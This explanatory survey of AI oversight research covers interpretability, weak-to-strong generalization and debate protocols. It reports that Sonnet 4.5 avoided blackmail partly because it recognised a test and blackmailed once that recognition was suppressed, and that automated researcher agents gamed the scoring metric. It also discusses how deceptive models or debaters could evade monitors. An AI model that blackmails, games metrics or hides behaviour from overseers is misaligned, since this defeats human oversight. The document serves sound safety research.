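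Anthropic also suppressed the ten most active word directions at each token. At the strongest setting, the model failed nearly all questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, but it could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Anthropic concludes that most of what a language model does doesn't involve the word directions. Suppressing them hurt the model's arithmetic less when it wrote out its working, probably because the text held intermediate results that it would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

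The 10% figure depends on the method, which covers only single-token words and so can miss concepts that take several tokens to express. The method finds almost nothing readable in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues can't rule out that it is missing something there.

Even so, the word directions can show the overseer that a model has recognised a test. In a fictional test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but after the researchers suppressed these and related words, it did so in 13. So it had behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

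Gurnee and colleagues caution that a harmful behaviour could become automatic enough to bypass the word directions. If a coding model inserted security flaws as automatically as Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines, an overseer who read every active word might find no sign of them.

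## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

An overseer who can't follow what happens inside a model can say which answers she thinks are right. A developer can then train the model on these labels and hope it learns the task she had in mind rather than her mistakes. Similarly, someone with a poor ear can hum a tune to a pianist. If the pianist knows the tune, he plays the right notes even where the hum was wrong, and the person humming doesn't need to understand how he does it.

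*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the strong model already has the knowledge it needs for the task. It argues that a model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. The weak model's labels then only have to show the strong model which part of its existing knowledge to use.

Picking out one distinction that a strong model already represents can take little information. Suppose the model represents a million unrelated yes/no distinctions and the overseer wants one of them. Identifying it takes 20 bits. If each of her labels is right 60% of the time and her errors are random, a label carries about 0.029 bits, so in principle she needs only about 690 labels, however many weights the model has. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove a related result for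 two-layer networks, in which the number of labels needed depends on the size of the part of the model's knowledge that is relevant to the task, not on the much larger size of its inputs.

Random errors are easier to overcome than systematic ones, though. If the overseer's errors are systematic, the model may also represent what she would say. Her predicted answers would fit all of her labels, while the true answers fit only 60% of them, so with enough labels, training would favour imitating her.

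### Three training runs

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tested the idea with a weak model in place of the human overseer. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. For each task, they did three training runs:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
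2. They trained a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

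If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling model.

The experiments used three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense, with every question converted to a choice between two answers. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. The third task was reward modelling, a step in training ChatGPT, in which the model had to predict which of several chatbot responses people would prefer.

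| Task | PGR from the weak labels alone | PGR with the best extra method |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even for very large gaps, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Nearly 0.8 for the largest gap |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and above 0.4 for some small gaps | Higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4, but only by using correct answers to decide when to stop training |

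Students beat their supervisors in nearly every case, but the methods meant to improve their results further didn't work in every setting. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. When the supervisor and student were close in size, the added term made results slightly worse.

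On chess, they used a chain in which each model labelled examples for a slightly larger one. This helped because the PGR in chess was high when the two models were close in size and low when they were far apart. The chain helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without using people's preferences, which raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

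Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models. They describe their methods as proofs of concept and don't recommend using them yet.

### What the recovered gap hides

A PGR of 0.75 doesn't show which mistakes the student still makes. Suppose the models in the example above answer 100 yes/no questions. The supervisor gets 40 wrong and the student gets 25 wrong, but this can happen in very different ways:

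| Supervisor's errors that the student copies | New errors by the student | Questions on which they agree |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 0 | 85 |
| 20 | 5 | 75 |
| 0 | 25 | 35 |

Burns and colleagues found that students trained in the ordinary way agreed with their supervisors at a high rate, often noticeably higher than the supervisors' own accuracy. When agreement exceeds accuracy, the student must be copying some of the supervisor's errors. In the middle row, for example, the two models agree on 75 questions, but the supervisor is right on only 60, so both must be wrong on at least 15. The confidence term mainly reduced this copying. In a few of its most successful cases, the student's answers matched the truth more often than they matched the labels it had learned from.

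The PGR also counts every error equally. One of the 25 errors might be a misjudged film review, and another might be the approval of code that deletes a company's customer records. If a student gets the review right but still approves the code, its PGR rises even though the overseer's main problem remains.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

One explanation is that the student can't reproduce all of the supervisor's errors. The misfit is the amount by which the student fails to match the labels, and in a simple case it guarantees an improvement.

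Suppose the task is to predict house prices. Let $f$ be the true price, $g$ the supervisor's label and $s$ the student's prediction, and write $\|g-f\|^2$ for the average squared difference between $g$ and $f$ over all houses. Assume that the student ends up with whichever function in its repertoire is closest to the labels, that the repertoire contains the true function, and that it also contains every blend of any two functions in it. Then

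$$\|s-f\|^2 \;\le\; \|g-f\|^2 - \|g-s\|^2$$

In words, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

To prove this, move the student's predictions a small fraction $t$ of the way from $s$ towards the truth. The result is a blend of two functions in the repertoire, so it can't be closer to the labels than $s$ is:

$$\|g-s-t(f-s)\|^2 \ge \|g-s\|^2$$

Let $\langle a,b\rangle$ be the average product of $a$ and $b$. Expanding the left side and dividing by $t$ gives $t\|f-s\|^2 \ge 2\langle g-s, f-s\rangle$. This holds however small $t$ is, so $\langle g-s, f-s\rangle$ can't be positive. Therefore

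$$\|g-f\|^2 = \|g-s\|^2 + \|f-s\|^2 - 2\langle g-s,f-s\rangle \;\ge\; \|g-s\|^2 + \|f-s\|^2$$

and moving the misfit to the other side gives the inequality.

For example, suppose half of the houses have red doors, and door colour has nothing to do with value. The supervisor overprices every house by £2,000, then adds another £6,000 if the door is red and subtracts £6,000 if it isn't. Its labels are therefore £8,000 too high for houses with red doors and £4,000 too low for the others. In thousands of pounds, its average squared error is $(8^2 + 4^2)/2 = 40$. A student that can't take door colour into account averages out the £6,000 errors but still learns to overprice every house by £2,000. Its squared error is 4, and the misfit is 36.

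The student improves here because it can't represent a liking for red doors. This gives little reason to be hopeful about more capable models, since a model trained on millions of human conversations probably can represent such a preference.

Charikar and others proved the general version of this result in 2024. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends it to a measure of the difference between probability distributions, again under certain assumptions. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the supervisor's accuracy isn't enough to predict the benefit. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors.

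The misfit also can't show whether the student is more accurate than its supervisor unless the student can represent the truth. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that are consistent with the same labels and the same student, so the misfit is 1 under both. Under one, the student's squared error is 8.25 and its supervisor's is 11.25. Under the other, the student's is 4.25 and its supervisor's is 3.25, so training made things worse. An overseer without any correct answers couldn't tell which case she was in, however many unlabelled examples she had. Li and Cai's results cover students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which isn't true of a language model when training changes all its weights.

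### Stopping before the student learns the errors

A student may not learn all of its teacher's errors, even if it could represent them. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse linear models that learn some patterns much faster than others. Such a student can learn the main patterns in the teacher's labels while filtering out much of the noise that the teacher picked up in its own training.

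Limiting the number of labels can have a similar effect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and student that are equally capable linear models, with the student trained until it fits its labels exactly. The student can do better than the teacher when it has enough labels to learn the task but not so many that it copies the teacher's noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to language-model experiments by Busbridge and others, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

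Burns and colleagues saw signs of this too. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end, but they needed the correct answers to find the peak.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyze theoretically how a student's error depends on when it stops training. They study two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and measure error on a scale where a model that always answers zero scores 1. A student that trains forever ends up with the teacher's error, but if it stops at the right time, its error shrinks in proportion to the square of the teacher's. For example, when the teacher's error falls by a factor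 of 10, the student's falls by a factor of 100.

They also show that the student's error can never be smaller than the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.5 can't produce a student with an error below 0.25, no matter when training stops. An overseer who is badly wrong therefore can't expect this effect to help much.

The quadratic improvement depends on the student being infinitely wide and on the function it has to learn containing patterns of only one level of complexity. If the function mixes simple and complex patterns, the patterns may need different stopping times, and the improvement can be smaller. Oliveira and Paquette prove their theorems for formulas that approximate the networks' errors. They assume that these formulas become exact for data with very many dimensions, and their simulations support this.

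### What pretraining contributes

The networks in that theory start untrained, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal before it sees the first label. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which learning a task means finding the correct direction in a space with many dimensions. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the correct one, and a student that starts there learns practically nothing on the difficult tasks the paper considers, even from correct labels.

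In their theory, pretraining puts the student close enough to the right direction for the weak labels to pull it closer. If $r$ is its distance from the right solution, they prove that the pull is at least

$$\mu r^2 - \phi r$$

where $\mu$ depends on the task and $\phi$ is a limit on the bias in the supervisor's labels. This is positive only while $r$ is greater than $\phi/\mu$. With $\mu = 1$ and $\phi = 0.1$, for example, the guarantee runs out at a distance of 0.1. More labels with the same bias wouldn't extend it, so the student improves at first and then gets stuck.

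Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining) from two families of open language models. Early checkpoints did not beat their weak supervisors but later ones did, and the change was fairly abrupt. This fits the idea that training on the labels makes use of knowledge the student already has.

Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on correct answers to read the answer to each question from a model's activations. The probes were right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels, while a model trained fully on correct answers scored 82%. So even training on labels with many mistakes made the correct answers easier to find in the model's activations. After this training, the model's own answers were less accurate than the probes', which suggests that it sometimes had the right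 answer in its activations but gave the wrong one.

### Learning which labels to trust

A teacher that is often wrong may still be reliable on some questions. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether each of the teacher's labels was correct, using the teacher's activations as input. They trained this network on one dataset with known answers, used it to score the teacher's labels on another, and gave the student only the highest-scoring labels.

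The table shows the percentage of correct answers in two of their tests, which used open models from the Qwen3 family. In the first, a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters supervised a student with 14 billion. In the second, a teacher with 1.7 billion supervised a student with 4 billion.

| | World knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teacher | 52.6 | 4.3 |
| Student before training | 79.4 | 10.9 |
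| Student trained on unfiltered labels | 86.0 | 19.6 |
| Student trained on trusted labels | 87.1 | 22.0 |
| Student trained on correct labels | 87.0 | 22.9 |

The trusted labels worked almost as well as correct ones, or slightly better. The difference was statistically significant in three of eight tests of world knowledge, and in one of those three the trusted labels were better. Some of the trusted labels were wrong, including nearly a third of those in the mathematics test.

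Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure improvement from the student's score before training instead of using the PGR. On that scale, the trusted labels recovered 101% of the possible gain in world knowledge and 92.5% in mathematics. In the world knowledge test, the student was already far better than its teacher before training, and would have had a PGR of 0.78 without seeing any labels. A capable student may therefore have a high PGR even when its supervisor contributed very little.

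The method needs some correct answers, though they can come from an easier dataset. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the trust scores got worse when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A more basic obstacle is that nobody can read a human supervisor's activations, so a developer would need some other sign of when the supervisor's judgements are reliable.

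### AI agents as researchers

AI systems can also find better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to raise the PGR. The supervisor was a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

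Several of the agents' methods used the student's knowledge to select reliable labels. One trained the student only on examples whose labels fitted patterns in its activations, and reached 0.75. Another used a version of epiplexity, treating an example as more reliable if the student's loss on it fell a lot during training, and reached 0.62.

A method that reached 0.93 first looked for a direction in the student's activations that gave consistent verdicts regardless of the order of the two responses. This search needs no labels, but it doesn't show which end of the direction means "better". The agent chose the end that agreed with most of the weak labels, which took one bit of information from them. The method used the labels again in training, so they contributed more than one bit, but it relied mostly on what the student already represented.

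The methods didn't all transfer to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the improvement was only half a point, which could have been chance. (Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the method Wen and colleagues describe had a PGR of 0.78.)

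The agents also looked for shortcuts. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On coding, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

Even the legitimate methods relied on scores calculated from the correct answers, which an overseer of a superhuman system wouldn't have. The agents couldn't see the answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR. The experiment shows that agents can find good methods when somebody can score those methods. A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), had agents reduce known problems such as deception and sycophancy instead of raising the PGR, but they still had a target they could measure.

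### When the weak supervisor is a person

Burns and colleagues describe two important ways their experiments differ from people supervising superhuman models, and both could make their results look too good. The more serious is that human errors may be much easier to imitate than a small model's. Their large models had no reason to learn what a smaller model would say, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they are very good at predicting what people will say.

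Suppose people label 10,000 answers and get 90% right, but consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A student that learns what people find convincing could match all 10,000 labels, while one that learns which answers are true will match only 9,000. Burns and colleagues trained students on labels with different kinds of supervisor errors, and the students did better when the errors were hard to imitate. The confidence term could help even with easily imitated errors, but it strengthens the student's existing predictions, so it would be little use if the student also favored confident answers.

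The other difference is that the models may have seen human answers to similar questions during pretraining. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any human text, which could make it harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues tested one example of this using image models that had learned without any labels. The models did considerably better than their supervisor, AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012. That is encouraging, but recognising objects in photographs is a task that people can check.

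For tasks that people can't check, nobody can do the third training run, so the ceiling and the PGR are unknown. Burns and colleagues suggest looking for signs of success that don't require correct answers. A good student should disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, give answers that are consistent with one another, and not have to change much to learn the task. They don't claim these signs are enough, and a student that had learned what people find convincing might show some of them too. They also propose testing the analogy with people, for instance by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise today's strongest models.

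A few reliable answers, perhaps from debate between AI systems, would help a lot. Li and Cai show that the number needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many directions remain uncertain, not on the size of the student's representation. In the middle row of the table of copied errors, student and supervisor disagree on 25 questions out of 100, and the student is right on 20 of those 25. If experts settled 20 such disagreements, they would side with the student about 16 times. If the student and supervisor were equally reliable, the chance of experts siding with the student at least 16 times would be only about one in 170.

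That would be good evidence that the student had improved on its supervisor, but it wouldn't reveal the errors they share. In the same example, the two models agree on 75 questions and are both wrong on 20 of those. An overseer who only investigates disagreements will never look at those 20.

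## Debate before a judge with limited computation

Experts can settle a disagreement between two models only if they can work out the answer themselves. In AI debate, the models keep arguing until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a judge to check. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models to win such debates. They hoped honesty would be the winning strategy, because it may be harder to lie than to refute a lie.

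### One disputed payment out of 1,024

Suppose a charity made 1,024 payments last year, and two AI systems, Alice and Bob, disagree about the total. Alice says it is £500,000 and Bob says it is less. The judge can look up any payment but has no time to add them all up.

Alice has to give separate totals for the first 512 payments and the last 512. She says £260,000 and £240,000. If these didn't add up to £500,000, she would lose at once. If the true total is £499,000, at least one of her two figures must be wrong, and Bob, who has done the sums, points to a wrong one. Alice then splits those 512 payments into two groups of 256 and gives a total for each, and Bob again points to a wrong one. After ten halvings only one payment is left. Alice says it was £1,900, the judge looks it up and finds £900, and Alice loses.

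The judge has done ten additions and looked up one payment, instead of doing 1,023 additions. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given true figures at every step, and Bob would have had no error to point out. The debate does not establish the right total, though. If Bob claims it is £499,000, he has to defend that figure in the same way.

Doubling the number of payments adds only one halving, so a billion payments would take thirty. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below some large number. Their judge only has to add, subtract and test a single number at the end.

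In a faster version called cross-examination, Alice writes out the whole calculation and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little the judge then has to read. For a calculation made of $m$ simple yes/no operations, the judge needs at most

$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits. With about a million operations that is 23 bits: 20 to find the step Bob named, and 3 for its two inputs and its result. No method could do much better, because any question that depends on a million bits of data needs at least 20. These figures count only the judge's reading. Alice may have to write out a million steps, and the debaters in this theory have unlimited computing power.

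### What debate could settle in theory

To find out how much a debate could settle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program $H$. It reads the question $q$ and the debaters' statements, and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which computer scientists call polynomial time. If only Alice speaks, she wins when some statement satisfies $H$. This covers the problems known as NP, whose answers are easy to check with the right hint, such as a factor of a large number. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply. With more turns, she wins if

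$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$$

which means that she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on to the end.

Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow polynomially too, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it. One problem in PSPACE is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Two perfect players could settle this by playing a single game, and a novice could count the score.

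The result assumes that both debaters play optimally, that the judge always applies $H$ correctly, and that the question has a precise definition. Real debates may violate all three assumptions. If two Go players are imperfect, the one who starts in a winning position may lose. A human judge may find a bad argument convincing, and nobody has written a program $H$ for judging whether a contract is fair. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies.

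They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits, using a judge network that could see only six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing a pixel to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. When the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance, the judge was right only 74.4% of the time. The experiment limited the judge's information rather than its computing time, as many later experiments also did.

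### When the honest debater can't keep up

Bob can easily add up 1,024 payments. But suppose the debate is about the state of a simulation after $2^{100}$ steps. Alice states what its state was halfway through, and Bob has to say which half contains the error. To be sure, he would need to run the simulation for $2^{99}$ steps, which no computer could do. The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that an honest debater with a real computer could beat a liar.

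*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of work. If the disputed computation takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about $T \log T$, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of questions that people have to answer doesn't grow with $T$.

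Some steps in the computation may be human judgements. In one of the paper's examples, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge the study. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of human ratings needed can be very large even if it doesn't grow. If shifting the probabilities of all the human judgements by one percentage point shifts the probability of the final answer by at most one point, the paper's formula gives about 20 million ratings to settle the dispute. If the final answer were ten times as sensitive, it would take a hundred times as many. (The constants differ in a version that the researchers checked with Lean.) The proof is meant to establish how the number of ratings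 scales, not to give a practical estimate.

For problems with a full mathematical definition, a judge can in theory check a single powerful model without an opponent. The classic theorems behind this fail when some steps are human judgements that nobody can write as code, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use two competing models. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies ways to check a single model even when the problem includes such judgements.

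Doubly-efficient debate only covers work that a person could have checked in full, given enough time. Alice has to write out the complete argument before Bob picks a step to challenge. For a change like the Bun translation, she would have to justify all million lines in enough detail to answer any objection, even though the judge would read only a tiny part of her argument.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

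Alice would have much less work to do if she gave a rough outline and filled in only the parts that Bob challenges, as she did with the payments. But in 2020 Beth Barnes, who was then running experiments on debate, described a problem with this, now known as obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which part is false.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, the 617-digit challenge number, is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, without revealing its factors, so both Alice and her opponent, Bob, know the claim is false. But the rules require Bob to find the flaw in Alice's argument. She points out that any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. She then claims that there is no factor in the lower half of that range and none in the upper half.

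One of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which. If he guesses, Alice splits the half he picked in two again. It would take about a thousand halvings to get down to a single number, and Bob has practically no chance of guessing right every time. Alice can do this without knowing where the flaw is herself.

Each part of such an argument can also look very probable. If Alice splits the range into 1,000 pieces and only one contains a factor, a piece chosen at random has a 99.9% chance of containing none, but her conclusion that the whole range contains none is certainly false. A judge who only sees that Bob can't find a flaw can't distinguish this argument from an honest one without flaws. The problem also arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments, so it isn't confined to contrived examples.

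### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only estimates how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and she has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw then picks an answer using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches hers.
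2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the question into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the smaller questions.
4. Another random draw picks one of these combinations. The judge's program works out what it implies for the larger question and compares this with Bob's earlier probability. Alice gains if the difference is in the direction she predicted, and loses if it is in the other.
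5. Alice chooses one of the smaller questions, and they return to move 2 with that question and Bob's probability for it.
6. When the question is simple enough, a person answers it. Alice gains or loses depending on how far Bob's probability was from that answer, and whether she predicted the direction.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and the stakes grow from round to round.

Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 is prime, and splits the range of possible factors into ten pieces. Bob says that each piece has a 90% chance of containing no factor and that exactly one piece contains one, so his estimates still imply that the number isn't prime. Alice picks a piece and says that 90% is too low. If someone could check that piece, she would be right nine times in ten, gaining 0.1 each time, and wrong once, losing 0.9, so on average she would gain nothing. To do better, she would have to know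 something about where the factor is.

But Bob could abuse this power against an honest opponent. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of which must hold. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong, but gives each step a 99% chance of being right. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any of them, even though together they imply that her conclusion is false.

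To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. Suppose that each smaller answer has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, however the errors are arranged. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

The 100-step argument has $\rho = 100$, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. An argument that combines many separate pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose 600 out of 900 studies find that a drug works. At least 150 of those 600 must be wrong to remove the majority. If 150 of them are chosen at random to be wrong, each of the 600 has a 25% chance of error and the majority is certain to disappear, so $\rho = 4$.

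Let $d$ be the number of times the debaters split a question. An honest Alice who has a stable argument, and can answer every smaller question in it, earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. If Alice instead gives the right answer to only a fraction $a$ of the questions, some Bob can limit her average reward to

$$\frac{a}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as anyone likes, at the cost of more work for Bob. Training that rewards Alice for winning should therefore push her towards correct answers. With $\rho = 4$ and five splits, she would need on the order of $4^5$, or 1,024, debates to get a useful signal. If Bob had to guess which of ten parts was wrong at every split, it would take about 100,000.

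A true answer loses if the only arguments for it are fragile, but the limit on a dishonest Alice holds whether or not the arguments are stable. The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers to avoid rewarding false ones. Requiring stable arguments would rule out many mathematical proofs, for which the researchers suggest using Lean instead.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody could use it in practice. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces a good enough Bob. Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of smaller questions in each round. Going from two questions to ten multiplies the paper's bound on that work by about 84 million. The guarantees apply to averages over many questions, so the result of a single debate can still be wrong.

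The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error. Neither version of the theorem covers a person who answers the final question incorrectly.

### Judges who couldn't read the story

Most early experiments with human judges used questions about long stories that the debaters had read. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and others gave the judges a short time to look at the story, and debate didn't make them more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael and others hid the story from the judges completely, and debate did help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael's group attributed the difference partly to hiding the story and partly to longer debates in which judges could ask questions. Judges in the 2024 experiments couldn't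 see the story either, and training models to win debates made the judges more accurate.

Other studies from 2024 compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Akbir Khan and others found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. Consultancy is a weak standard for debate to beat, because an overseer would rarely choose an adviser who argues for the wrong answer that often.

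Hiding the story leaves the judge with less information than the debaters, but the arguments may still be easy to follow. A judge who had time to read the story might answer every question without help. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a person can judge an argument that is too difficult for her. Zachary Kenton and others also tested judges that had all the material but were weaker models than the debaters. In some of these tests, debate did worse than letting the judge answer alone.

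### Judges who expect the model to be right

Judges in most of these experiments didn't know which answer the model really favoured. An overseer often does know, and may expect a capable model to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people difficult questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They estimated how likely each answer was, talked to the model, and then estimated again. Before the conversation, half of them also read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

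Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Both findings can hold because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong. If a method leads people to reject 12 more of every 100 wrong answers but also 4 more of every 100 right ones, their overall accuracy stays the same. An overseer mainly worried about rare, serious errors might still prefer that method.

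In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online, and some also had guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. This approach helps less as models come to know everything their overseers know.

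### Letting the models change their minds

In a debate, each model has to defend its position even after hearing a good argument against it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, instead asked two models to find the point on which their disagreement turned, and let either adopt the other's answer. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level, on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The models had up to five turns, and then a much weaker model chose the final answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

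| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Separate advice from both models | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better of the two models alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Debate looks like a large improvement on the judge's own 19.6%. But one of the two models was right on every question, so choosing between them by tossing a coin would have given 50%. The debates told these judges which answers to consider, but on average did nothing to help them choose between the two. Disagreement resolution did better, though always trusting the better model would have done better still. (An overseer would have to know which model that was.)

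The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, also contributed very little to the result. When the two models agreed, it accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually persuaded each other of the wrong answer, and the judges' accuracy was below 40%. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution, perhaps because those judges could follow the arguments.

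Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow their instructions and reason reliably. This is reasonable for a developer who wants help with chemistry questions, but much less so for an overseer who suspects that the models share a reason to mislead her, because two such models could agree with each other.

### What the judge learns

At the end of the debate about the charity, the judge knows that Alice's total is wrong, but not whether she lied or made a mistake. Like proof checking, debate gives the judge a verdict on one answer but no description of either debater. After prover-estimator training, a developer could learn a little more, since Alice's average reward indicates how often she answers correctly, though only on questions like the ones in training.

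Some questions also don't reduce to a step that a judge can check. Whether to accept a job in another country may depend on a dozen considerations that are hard to compare. Alice can summarise them and Bob can challenge any one, but the judge may agree with Alice about each and still not know whether she has weighed them properly. An expert's intuition is hard to debate because there may be no argument for it that a person could follow, however much time they had. AlphaZero, for example, may choose a move because of a pattern in millions of numbers.

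Random steps are also hard to check. If Alice simulates a thousand coin tosses and reports a thousand heads, the result is implausible even though each toss is plausible on its own. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. The 2023 protocol deals with it by having both debaters supply the random numbers, so neither can choose the outcome. However, the protocol requires a reasonable amount of computation only if the final answer isn't very sensitive to small changes along the way.

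The secret password is harder still. Alice can prove that a model has one by typing it in. To argue that there isn't one, she can split the possible phrases into groups and say that none of them contains a password. But neither she nor Bob may be able to tell whether she is right unless they understand the model well enough to rule out whole groups at once.

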